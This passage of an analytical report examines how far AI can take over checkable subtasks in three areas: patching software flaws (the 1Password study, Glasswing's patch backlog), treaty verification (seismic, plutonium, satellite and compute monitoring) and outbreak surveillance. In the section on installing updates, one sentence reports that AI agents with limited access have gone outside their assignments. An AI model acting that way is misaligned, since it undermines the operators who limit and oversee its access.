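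1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on each flaw in three software environments and with nine versions of the instructions. Some versions correctly described the cause and the fix, and others were partly or wholly wrong. Twenty attempts at each combination produced 540 patches per model for each flaw, or 6,480 in total. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have searched for the official patch.

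| Result | Share of the 6,080 remaining patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Nearly all of the last group had left at least one way to attack the program. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, only 2.3 percent of patches fixed the old flaw and added a new one, and another 2.2 percent added a new one without fixing the old. But more than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the known route to a dangerous piece of code but left that code in the program, where another route might reach it.

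The share of clean fixes was 31 percent with correct, carefully vetted guidance and 15 percent with a wrong account of the cause or the fix. If one subtask in a pipeline is to find the cause and the next is to write the patch, a mistake in the first roughly halves the success rate of the second. Even when the first is done perfectly, the second still fails more than two thirds of the time.

Each attempt cost $2 to $3, and about one in four produced a clean fix, so a clean fix cost roughly $10 to generate. The main expense is identifying the clean fix, and 1Password's figures don't include that work.

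Critics of the study said that default tool settings, cost limits and deliberately misleading instructions may have held the models back. This is a reasonable complaint about the 26 percent figure, but the part about misleading instructions hardly applies to the 31 percent figure. The study also can't show how AI does on ordinary flaws, because it tested six hard ones and the results varied widely among them. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) used an older style of test and found similarly poor results. Of 319 AI patches for 64 Java flaws, 24.8 percent were fully correct.

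These studies conflict less than they appear to. A coordinator with a thousand routine flaws, each causing a clear crash near its source, should expect results closer to Team Atlanta's 71 percent. The flaws that worry defenders most are often more like 1Password's, with a cause in one part of the program and symptoms in another. These are hard to split into narrow tasks because the problem is in how those parts interact.

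One simple way to get better patches is to have several agents patch the same flaw and ask a model to pick the best of the patches that pass. When Team Atlanta did this, three candidates were enough to match or beat the best single agent in nearly every trial. Unlike the voting in the Towers of Hanoi run, this method lets the selector compare the patches. A patch that repairs the cause tends to look simpler than one that adds extra checks. The method still fails if no agent writes a good patch.

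### Where the work piled up

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partner organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. The partners searched their own software, and Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for the open-source search, which stood as follows on November 2.

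| Stage | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms had reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without outside review, sometimes at their own request, so the reported flaws are not a subset of the reviewed ones. Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws, or less than 2 percent of the candidates.

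By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures posted to a security mailing list in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Anthropic's first explanation for the low number of patches, given in *Project Glasswing* (2026) at the same time, was that the count came too early. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic predicted many more patches soon. It also admitted that it was probably missing some patches and that the low number reflected "a genuine problem".

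By November, every flaw in the May count was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, about 60 percent would still have been open. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number reported but unpatched grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At 23 patches a week, clearing that backlog would take nearly four years, even with no new reports. Some of the reports are false alarms, and maintainers will decide that other flaws aren't worth fixing, so the real backlog is smaller, but there is no sign in the figures that it is shrinking.

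Outsiders doubt the numbers for other reasons. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's own detailed ledger in September and found 421 patches on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. Garrity's employer sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

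Garrity's most useful finding is that Claude rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. Judging severity is a subtask with no test to settle it. Errors matter because maintainers use the rating to decide what to fix first, and it can't help them do that if nearly everything is rated urgent. He also found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

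Each report takes a person's time, whether or not it is right. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of devices, received five findings from Mythos. By Garrity's account, three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. In early 2026, Stenberg had already stopped paying rewards for reports to curl because so many were worthless text from language models. Anthropic's reports are much better than those, but they go to the same maintainers, and Anthropic says that several maintainers asked it to slow down so they would have time to write patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

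The maintainers are overwhelmed mostly by real flaws, not by false alarms as in the usual base-rate problem. The firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed. Flaws have become easier to find, but the same few people, many of them volunteers, still have to read the reports, decide what to do and make the repairs. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 60 percent of maintainers had quit or thought about quitting.

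### From a patch to a safe machine

A patch protects nobody until people install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the old version is weak. Anthropic's count of patched flaws includes a flaw once its patch is published, whether or not people have installed it.

Kumari reports on a study by IBM and Red Hat which found that organizations took an average of about 55 days to fix serious flaws in their applications. A separate study found that half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days. If organizations fix the same share of the remaining flaws each day, about 84 percent are left after 90 days and 24 percent after two years.

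A company may delay patching because it doesn't know that it uses the image library, which came inside another product, or because its version is so old that the new release would break something else. IBM and Red Hat estimated that a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component would affect 285,000 applications, and that fixing them one at a time would take engineers 5.7 million hours, or 20 hours per application, even with the patch already written. A fix that many organizations can reuse would save much of this time, though each would still have to test and install it.

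Researchers have studied adapting patches to older software versions less than writing them. It looks well suited to AI because it has a clear input (a working patch), a clear output and often a set of tests. But agents are weak at preserving behavior, which is a worry here because people mostly stay on an old version to keep its behavior unchanged.

### Gold Eagle

In July 2026 the US government set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to deal with the flood of software flaws. The White House (2026) promised it would receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", using federal agencies' existing powers. According to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, reports travel through VINCE, an existing platform from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, uses to report flaws to vendors. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to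 Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* adds that the program should make it easier to do the first sorting of reports, and that CISA intends it to supplement private efforts.

The results so far are modest or unknown. The government said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking reports and coordinating the scans that verify them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the announcement left out basic details, including who would take part and which AI developers would supply models. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* reported that security experts were skeptical.

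Central sorting could still reduce duplicate work. If five companies' models find the same flaw, the maintainer should get one report instead of five. Federal agencies also needn't all scan the same code. But the backlog is in the steps after intake and ranking, so a clearinghouse that speeds up those two steps will lengthen the maintainers' queue unless it also sends patches, money or people.

### Can AI take over the later steps?

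The best evidence that AI can help patch flaws comes from organizations that own the code they are fixing. Anthropic says that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of a product for scanning and repairing code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. These are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody has audited how many of the 2,100 patches would survive the scrutiny that 1Password applied. Even so, 2,100 patches in three weeks is far more than the 629 reported flaws that open-source maintainers patched in a year of Anthropic's searching.

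The models were similar, so the difference must come mostly from the organizations. A business has paid engineers, knows how its software should behave and can merge a change the same afternoon. An outsider who reports a flaw to a volunteer has none of these advantages. This suggests that funding maintainers would speed up patching more than a better patch-writing model would.

Google DeepMind has tried sending open-source projects finished patches along with reports of the flaws. Its agent CodeMender looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and checks it with several tools, and human researchers review the patch before it goes out. CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes in six months when the company announced it in October 2025. That is a small number compared with the flaws Anthropic has reported, but maintainers can read a good patch faster than they can write one.

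Both companies keep a person at the end of the process. According to the product description for Anthropic's *Claude Security*, nothing ships without the customer's approval. When asked about the FLAWED results, Anthropic told 1Password that checks should run the patched program, not just read the patch, and that experts should remain the final reviewers for now. The results support this advice, because if a fifth of passing patches are wrong, a project that merged 100 of them unread would take in about 20 bad ones.

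That share may keep falling. On the same flaws, it fell from 38 percent with Claude Code in 2025 to about 20 percent with the best agents of early 2026. Stronger tests, several candidate patches and longer fuzzing all reduce it further, and they run without people. Within a few years, a project could plausibly accept patches for simple flaws in well-tested code automatically, with a random audit like the one described earlier to catch a decline in quality.

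Installation could also go faster. Phones and browsers already update themselves using fixed programs, without any AI. A language model could help by identifying which products contain the image library, or by testing an update on a copy of a hospital's systems. An agent that installed updates by itself would need control of every machine it served. The proposal tries to avoid giving one system that kind of access, and agents with less access have already gone outside their assignments. A hospital can instead have the model prepare and test the update and an ordinary program install it, provided the staff can undo the update. Someone still has to agree to take the X-ray viewer out of service during installation.

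## Monitoring compliance with treaties

Treaty monitoring has fewer conclusive checks than software repair. An engineer who doubts a patch can run the program again, but a government can't search another country's whole territory to check a declaration, and the other side may be trying to mislead it. Monitors usually have more time than engineers, though, because a missile base takes years to build.

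For the launcher treaty in the first section, monitoring would take six steps:

1. Each state declares how many launchers it has and where they are.
2. Satellites, sensors and inspectors collect evidence.
3. Software and analysts look for anomalies, such as a launcher at an undeclared site.
4. Analysts work out what caused each anomaly and who was responsible.
5. One government asks the other for an explanation.
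6. Governments judge whether the other side has broken the treaty.

Collecting evidence and looking for anomalies are easy to split into narrow tasks, because an analyst can compare one site with one line of a declaration. Finding the cause of an anomaly is harder to split, because a new fence, a fuel delivery and an intercepted phone call may mean something only when one person sees all three.

### Listening for nuclear tests

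The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It opened for signature in 1996 but will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several still haven't. CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring network. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the network had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, out of a planned 321. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, and others pick up sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases.

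At each seismic station, software compares the latest short stretch of signal with a longer average and records a detection when the signal jumps. At CTBTO's data center, another program works out which detections came from the same event and estimates when and where each event happened. One, four and six hours after the recordings, the program produces a list of events. The center uses the early lists to decide which auxiliary stations to ask for more data.

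Analysts then review the six-hour list event by event. They correct arrival times, add signals the program missed, separate events it merged, and delete events that never happened. They also search for real events that aren't on the list. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which includes only events that at least three primary stations recorded.

Grouping detections into events is a checkable subtask because an analyst can examine the signals and judge whether they belong to the same event. But the automatic list still requires a lot of work from analysts, who rejected more than 58 percent of its events in the data behind *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026).

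### What NET-VISA changed

The center's older software dates from the 1990s and builds events only from stations that detected something. NET-VISA, a newer program that began as a poster at a 2009 conference, also considers the stations that detected nothing. It compares the explanation that the event was real with the explanation that the detections were noise or belonged to something else. The event's score is the ratio of the two probabilities.

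Missed detections can change the result, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Detections at three distant stations fit a single event so well that they multiply the odds that it happened by 8,000. The older software would have used only these detections. But four closer stations would each have a 90 percent chance of detecting such an event, and none of them did. If the event was real, the probability of four misses is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. Together, the detections and misses multiply the odds by 8,000/10,000, or 0.8, so the evidence is slightly against the event.

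Every week, NET-VISA also uses the last 60 days of analysts' corrected events to update its estimates of how far arrival times and directions at each station tend to be off. The center chose 60 days by testing several periods and weighting a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one.

From July 2018 to July 2019 the center ran both programs on the same detections and compared their lists with the reviewed bulletin.

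| Measure | Older software | NET-VISA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the bulletin's events that the automatic list contained | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Share of the automatic events that were not in the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many of the bulletin's events as the older program. It barely reduced the unwanted entries, which still made up more than half its list. Some of these entries were real events too small for the bulletin, so the second row overstates the false alarms.

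The bulletin is also an imperfect standard, because the analysts who wrote it started from the older program's list. A separate test used events from 2013 that seismologists had confirmed and located independently. NET-VISA found more of them than either the older program or the analysts did.

NET-VISA, the better program, made more work for analysts. They began using its extra events in January 2018, and over the next 1,200 days they confirmed about seven more events a day than before, an increase of 4.6 percent.

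One worry was that NET-VISA might overlook a nuclear test in a place that rarely has earthquakes, because its score depends partly on past earthquakes. To allow for this, the designers had given every place on Earth some chance of an event. North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5. The location part of that score was −12.7, compared with −4.4 for the best location that year, so testing in a quiet area lowered the score by about 8 points. The penalty would matter more for a very small explosion that few stations detected.

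In 2025, 16 years after the poster, a working group of the treaty's signatories approved NET-VISA's list as the starting point for the analysts' review. That is slow for software, but states that distrust one another had to accept the change. They didn't have to rely on the center's analysis, since they have the right to get the raw data as well as the bulletin and analyze it themselves. Many states can't yet use this right. Since 2022, CTBTO has run a program to help them, and 17 have set up or revived national data centers.

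*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a successor that works from the recorded waves instead of a list of detections. In tests, it found many more small events than existing systems at the same precision and cut the average location error by three quarters. It also compares new waves with those from earlier events nearby. The waves from North Korea's tests are very similar, so another test at the same site would be easier to recognize, though a state could avoid this comparison by moving to a new site.

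### From a tremor to an accusation

Most events in the bulletin are earthquakes. Explosions happen near the surface, so depth is a useful clue, but a sparse network often can't measure it well. Placing a shallow explosion deep underground is a worse mistake than placing a deep earthquake near the surface, because the first leads analysts to rule out an explosion that happened, while the second only wastes time.

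Radioactive gas is stronger evidence that an explosion was nuclear. But reactors and medical isotope factories also release radioactive xenon, and the background level varies widely around the world. Researchers have been measuring that background since 2008 so they can recognize a release that doesn't fit it.

Besides sensors, the treaty provides for consultation and clarification, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures (CTBTO, 2025). An inspection team could look for radioactive traces and a collapsed cavity, but only once the treaty is in force and its Executive Council has approved the visit. For now, inspectors can only practice. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports plans to ship about 150 tonnes of equipment for the first full exercise since 2014.

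The CTBTO never announces that a state has broken the ban. It passes its data and analysis to governments "for their assessment", which keeps the technical work out of the political dispute. This also leaves governments to decide whether someone has tested a weapon, which is the decision the system exists for.

### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for the peaceful purposes they have declared. Its inspectors handle plutonium much as auditors handle cash. For any period,

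missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock.

The answer is never exactly zero, because every measurement is a little off. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel, with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent. The uncertainty is then 80 kg, ten times the amount the IAEA counts as enough for a nuclear weapon.

The gap is larger than those two numbers suggest. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, σ, and inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest plant, they must ignore any apparent loss below 1.645σ. To have a 95 percent chance of being detected, a real loss must be twice that threshold, 3.29σ or 263 kg, which is enough for more than 30 weapons. To detect a loss of 8 kg as reliably, inspectors would need a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the plant's yearly plutonium.

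Better AI analysis of the same measurements couldn't close this gap, because measurements this imprecise look nearly the same whether or not 8 kg is missing. The inspectors need better measurements, more frequent ones, or a different kind of evidence. The next table shows what happens if they do the sum more often with the same 1 percent error.

| How often | Plutonium handled each time | σ | Loss that inspectors would catch 95% of the time |
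| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Monthly | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Weekly | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

The weekly calculation is optimistic because it ignores errors in measuring what is still in the tanks and pipes, and those errors don't shrink when the period is shorter. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each week, the inspectors would also get two or three a year. And a patient state could take 154 grams a week, a tenth of σ, and have 8 kg by the end of the year.

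Adding up the weekly results would help detect such slow theft if the errors were independent. The yearly σ would then be 1.54 × √52, or about 11 kg. But if one badly calibrated instrument reads 1 percent high every week, the errors add up to the full 80 kg. Repeated measurements, like copied checkers, help much less when their errors have a common cause.

### Reviewing the cameras

IAEA inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras where nuclear material would have to pass. A camera that takes a picture every five minutes takes about 105,000 a year, and most show nothing happening. Review software picks out the pictures in which something has changed, and researchers have been training newer programs to recognize particular objects, such as the heavy casks that carry used fuel. An inspector compares the movements recorded with what the operator declared.

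Flagging pictures for inspectors is close to an ideal subtask for a narrow system. The program needs access only to the pictures, and an inspector can check a flagged one in seconds. Inspectors can also compare the program's results with the operator's declarations. If the operator declared 40 cask movements and the program found 39, the inspectors know it missed one.

However, those answers cover only ordinary, declared movements. A state diverting fuel might use a container unlike any the program was trained on, or a route that no camera covers. To find such routes, inspectors study the building plans and check that the plant matches them, which requires judgment about the whole plant. Still, cameras and accounting fail for different reasons. A badly calibrated scale doesn't affect the camera, so a state has to get around both.

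### Missiles without inspectors

New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 on-site inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and objects to inspectors at its bases.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), written for Princeton University and the Federation of American Scientists, proposes an interim agreement that would rely on satellites. States would keep New START's limits and resume exchanging data. They would also deliberately show their weapons to each other's satellites, which Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

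Some of the subtasks are easy to check. Digging one US missile silo produced about 1,100 cubic meters of earth, which is hard to hide. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how, in 2021, independent researchers used satellite images to find 320 new silos in China. To monitor bombers, a program would find, classify and count the aircraft in radar images, which satellites can take at night and through clouds. A satellite with a sharper camera would then read codes painted on the aircraft. If two governments disagree about the count, their analysts can examine the same images together.

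Other subtasks need the host's help, and even then the answer may be uncertain. To show whether a silo holds a missile, the host would open the silo's door as a satellite passed. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimeters may not settle the question. In one picture of a submarine with open hatches, five bumps could be either missile canisters or protective water seals. To show how many warheads a missile carries, the host would remove its nose cover. Analysts could then count the objects underneath, but the count would be an upper limit because they couldn't tell a warhead from a decoy.

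A state could also time its cheating to avoid satellites, because their orbits are predictable. Loading one large Russian missile into a silo takes about 12 hours. A satellite that photographed the silo once a day at a random moment would have a 50 percent chance of catching any one loading, and would miss ten out of ten only about one time in 1,000. If the state knew when the satellite would pass, it could schedule each loading between passes and complete all ten unseen. The remedy is to photograph the silo more often than once every 12 hours, and Morić and Korda cite simulations in which commercial satellites achieve this.

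Warheads in storage are harder to watch. Morić and Korda accept that satellites probably can't detect every transfer of a few weapons. They propose some simple remedies, such as having the host lay metal chains across the access roads or cover the roads with packed sand. A truck would disturb the chains or sand, and software that compares radar images from before and after would flag the change. The IAEA already compares radar images this way to look for undeclared activity at nuclear sites.

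They argue that large violations would still be visible. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia's suspension, the US government was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded the treaty's limits on a large scale. Inspections had gaps as well. After inspectors named the base they would visit, the host had an hour to lock it down, and US inspectors saw Russia move mobile launchers out during that hour.

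These are good reasons to prefer satellite monitoring to no monitoring. But the best evidence comes from years when the treaty was still formally in force, and the proposal depends on rules that have now lapsed. Gleason (2020) warned that the formal ban on interfering with monitoring satellites would end along with New START. Without a new agreement, states have no obligation under New START to leave their launchers in view. Better image analysis would help with the counting, but it can't make states keep their launchers visible.

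### An AI system for the bioweapons ban

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* noted that the United States had opposed verification machinery for more than two decades, so the speech seemed to signal a change. As its title suggests, the article found little substance in the proposal.

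The early response was mostly diplomatic. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged governments to spend less time analyzing the proposal and use the political opening. In February 2026, a Geneva Solutions newsletter described a similar argument by David Stiefel, a biodefense official in the Biden administration, that Trump's interest might keep the convention alive. Both arguments may be right about the diplomacy, but the promise leaves open what data the AI would use, who would run it and what it would count as a violation.

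Narrow AI systems would suit parts of treaty monitoring. A language model could compare each state's yearly declarations with scientific articles, job advertisements and purchasing notices in dozens of languages. If a laboratory published work on a dangerous pathogen but was missing from the declarations, the model could flag it, and an analyst could read the article to check whether the flag was correct.

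The analyst would then have found only an omission, not a weapon. The convention bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so whether its use violates the convention depends partly on the purpose. There are also a great many legitimate laboratories and probably very few secret weapons programs, so nearly all the alarms would be false, as in the earlier calculation.

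Trust is a harder problem here than for the test ban. Other governments would have reason to suspect a model that the United States had built and trained on data it chose. Publishing the model might reassure them, but a cheating state could then test cover stories on a copy until one passed. Openness is less risky for the test ban because a state can't change how seismic waves travel through rock. Here, most of the evidence would be documents, many written by the state under suspicion. That state could stop publishing, or hide a weapons program inside a vaccine institute with a convincing paper trail.

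Such a system might be more useful for suggesting questions. A state could ask a neighbor to explain a missing laboratory without accusing it of anything, and the model would only need to be right often enough to make the questions worth asking.

### Agreements on AI itself

States may one day agree to limit AI development, for example by requiring a safety evaluation before anyone trains a model above a certain size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification for such rules. One is built into the AI chips, others use equipment outside the chips, and the rest rely on people, including whistleblowers.

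Most of the steps have a counterpart in plutonium monitoring. A state would declare its data centers and keep a log of the jobs that run there. Chips could sign certificates of the work they had done. Taps on the network could record traffic between chips, which is heavy when thousands of them train one model. Sensors could measure physical signals such as power use to estimate how much computing was done. Inspectors could then pick a few logged jobs at random, rerun parts of them and compare the results.

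Rerunning a job is a strong check, but even an honest rerun may differ slightly from the original. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and large groups of chips don't always add in the same order. If inspectors allow for small differences, a cheater has some room to hide changes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats exact replication as a separate topic.

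A perfect match would still show only that the logged job ran as recorded, not that the log was complete. Inspectors would need the network taps and sensors to look for unlogged computing, and the plutonium problem would recur there.

Suppose a state has a million AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed on average. If the sensors have an error of 1 percent, they can't account for the work of 10,000 chips. In 100 days those chips could perform

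10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The measurement error could therefore hide a training run more than three times that threshold. As with plutonium, a different kind of evidence helps, because a secret training run needs engineers as well as chips, and an engineer might disclose it.

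Each side would have to trust equipment it has reason to doubt. A state that buys chips from a rival's companies may suspect that the chips' reporting features leak secrets, while the rival may suspect that the buyer has tampered with those features. Monitoring devices separate from the chips could be easier to accept, because engineers from both sides could build and inspect them together. Inspectors would also have to rerun parts of a valuable model without being able to steal it.

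A state determined to cheat would probably avoid the monitored data centers. It could use undeclared chips, or divide the work among sites too small to attract attention. It could also stay within the computing limit and improve its training methods. Unlike a limit on missile launchers, a limit on computing weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. A limit that covers dangerous models when states sign the agreement may not cover them a few years later, and changing it would require another negotiation.

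### Who decides that a state has cheated

In each of these cases, people or machines can check much of the evidence, but governments still have to decide whether it shows a violation. Sometimes the treaty's terms are ambiguous. The test ban doesn't define a nuclear explosion, so states can disagree about whether it covers experiments that release a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and seismometer readings can't resolve that disagreement.

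Inspecting a weapon in person doesn't always help either. Under New START, US crews put hard covers over the warheads of Trident missiles during inspections to protect secrets. Russian inspectors were unhappy with the covers because they suspected that a missile could carry more than eight warheads. Both sides could describe exactly what the inspectors had seen, but they disagreed about whether it was good enough.

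The most important evidence is often secret. In 2019 President Trump published a classified satellite photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch. Amateurs soon worked out which satellite had probably taken it, and that US spy satellites could see details of 10 centimeters or less. Governments avoid such disclosures because they help opponents work out what a satellite can't see. An accuser may therefore have good evidence that it can't show. Commercial images avoid this problem when they are sharp enough. In February 2026 the United States gave more details of its allegation that China had carried out a nuclear test, according to Geneva Solutions. A government without access to secret US intelligence can check such a claim only against public evidence.

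Governments with the same evidence could reasonably reach different verdicts. Suppose they all accept that the evidence is ten times as likely if the suspect has cheated as if it hasn't. A government that began with a 1 percent suspicion should now put the chance of cheating at about 9 percent, while one that began at 30 percent should put it at 81 percent. A forecasting system might produce an estimate of the factor of ten that both would accept. It would be much harder for the system to produce an acceptable estimate of the starting probability, which depends on a long history that the two governments read differently.

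They also differ in what a mistake would cost them. Let F be the cost of a false accusation, M the cost of letting a real violation pass, and p the probability that the state has cheated. Accusing it makes sense if p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means that

p > F / (F + M).

A neighbor that fears the weapon may judge a missed violation (M) to be four times as bad as a false accusation (F), so it should accuse when the probability of a violation (p) is above 20 percent. A trading partner may judge a false accusation to be four times as bad as a missed violation, so it should accuse only above 80 percent. If p is 50 percent, the neighbor accuses and the trading partner doesn't, even though they agree on the facts.

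The test-ban data center could treat a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one, because a false event takes up only some of an analyst's time. The same weights would justify accusing a country of secret nuclear testing at a probability of 9 percent, and no technical committee could make that choice for 187 signatories.

The numbers in a treaty can be political too. New START's negotiators agreed that 18 inspections a year were enough for "effective verification", and Morić and Korda point out that a different political situation could justify a different number.

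They also observe that on-site inspections rarely uncovered a direct violation, and that a refusal to cooperate or answer questions was a better sign of cheating. That evidence doesn't exist until one government has asked another for an explanation, so an analyst told to reach a verdict from even a complete file of images and measurements wouldn't have it. Someone has to choose a question that an honest state could answer without giving away its secrets, and then decide whether a slow or partial reply reflects guilt, pride or ordinary bureaucracy.

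## Watching for disease outbreaks

A new disease can be harder to recognize than a missile launcher, because the first sign may be a few patients who seem to have flu. Health agencies have two main ways to catch such signs early. They scan news stories and official notices for reports of unusual illness, and they sequence genetic material from sewage or travelers' swabs. Both methods have seven steps.

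| Step | Scanning reports | Sequencing samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Collect | Gather news, notices and social media posts | Take sewage or nasal swabs |
| 2. Read | Translate and sort the text | Turn the genetic material into data |
| 3. Detect | Pick out reports of unusual illness | Flag unusual sequences |
| 4. Confirm | Test patients in a laboratory | Test the sample again, then look for patients |
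| 5. Assess | Judge how dangerous the outbreak is | The same |
| 6. Alert | Decide whom to warn, and how urgently | The same |
| 7. Act | Trace contacts, restrict travel, order vaccines | The same |

The first three steps split easily, because one worker can sort articles in Portuguese while another searches a sewage sample from Chicago. A laboratory can check many of the results in step 4. From step 5 on, the work depends on everything found in the earlier steps and on what a response would cost.

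### Reading the news

ProMED is a worldwide outbreak-reporting network with human moderators. HealthMap has scanned online news automatically since 2006. The World Health Organization's system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), collects articles for health agencies to screen. BlueDot, a company that sells similar analysis, detected the first COVID-19 outbreak before public health agencies raised the alarm, according to the review *AI-driven epidemic intelligence*. That was a success, regardless of how governments responded to the warning. But we can't tell from a single early detection how many outbreaks a system misses or how often its alerts are wrong.

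*Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* measured this for EIOS at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency. The institute's staff followed 56 sources through the system, which picked up 15 of 20 foreign health threats that the institute had reported. They had to screen 1,138 articles, about 76 for each threat found. A much larger set of sources would have picked up one more threat and saved half a day, but the staff would have had to screen 35,546 articles. The other four threats came from sources outside EIOS that aren't public.

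A person would need about 96 hours to review the extra articles at ten seconds each. A language model could read them overnight, and an officer could check its choices by reading the articles it flagged, so this subtask suits a system with a narrow assignment. The model would still have missed the four threats that no public source mentioned.

False alarms are common even when the software is set to look for a particular disease. *Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems* compared several systems on reports of H5N1 bird flu from March 2010. Depending on the system, between 3 and 24 percent of the alerts were real, so staff had to read 4 to 33 alerts to find one real event. Each system caught between 38 and 72 percent of the events, and together they caught 93 percent. Six systems that missed events independently would have caught at least 97 percent, even if five of them were as poor as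 the worst. The systems probably miss some of the same events, as systems that draw on the same newspapers would.

These systems are old, and newer software may do better. But any system of this kind can detect an outbreak only after someone has fallen ill and someone else has written about it.

### The failure of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor for flu-like illness, a figure that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes with a delay. In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that the estimate was more than double the CDC's figure. The estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

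*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) explains what had gone wrong. Google had chosen search terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with past flu seasons. When there are enough terms to choose from, some will match by accident. If a million unrelated terms each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching closely, about 100 will match. Searches about high school basketball matched because people play it in winter. Google's engineers removed the odd terms they noticed, but the tool still partly detected winter rather than flu. It completely missed the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, which began out of season.

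*AI-driven epidemic intelligence* adds that the model did not account for news coverage. When flu is in the news, healthy people search for it too.

The errors were easy to find because the CDC kept publishing its figures. Projecting from three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates than Google's tool, and Lazer and Kennedy report that combining the two did better than either. Google could have kept correcting its tool against the official figures, but there are no such figures for a tool that watches for unknown diseases.

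### Sequencing what is in the sewer

Infected people shed viruses into the sewers, sometimes before they feel ill. Most sewage monitoring uses PCR, a cheap and sensitive test that detects only the viruses it was designed for. Metagenomic sequencing instead breaks up all the genetic material in a sample and records the fragments as short strings of letters, called reads. A single sample can produce a billion reads.

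Most of those reads are useless for detecting outbreaks. Child, Airey and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses*, generated about 300 million pairs of reads per sample and learned little about human viruses except which ones were present, which PCR could have shown for much less money. According to the review *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, they could assign fewer than 0.6 percent of the reads to viruses, even after removing solids and bacterial cells. Most viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. The argument for sequencing therefore depends on viruses that have no PCR test.

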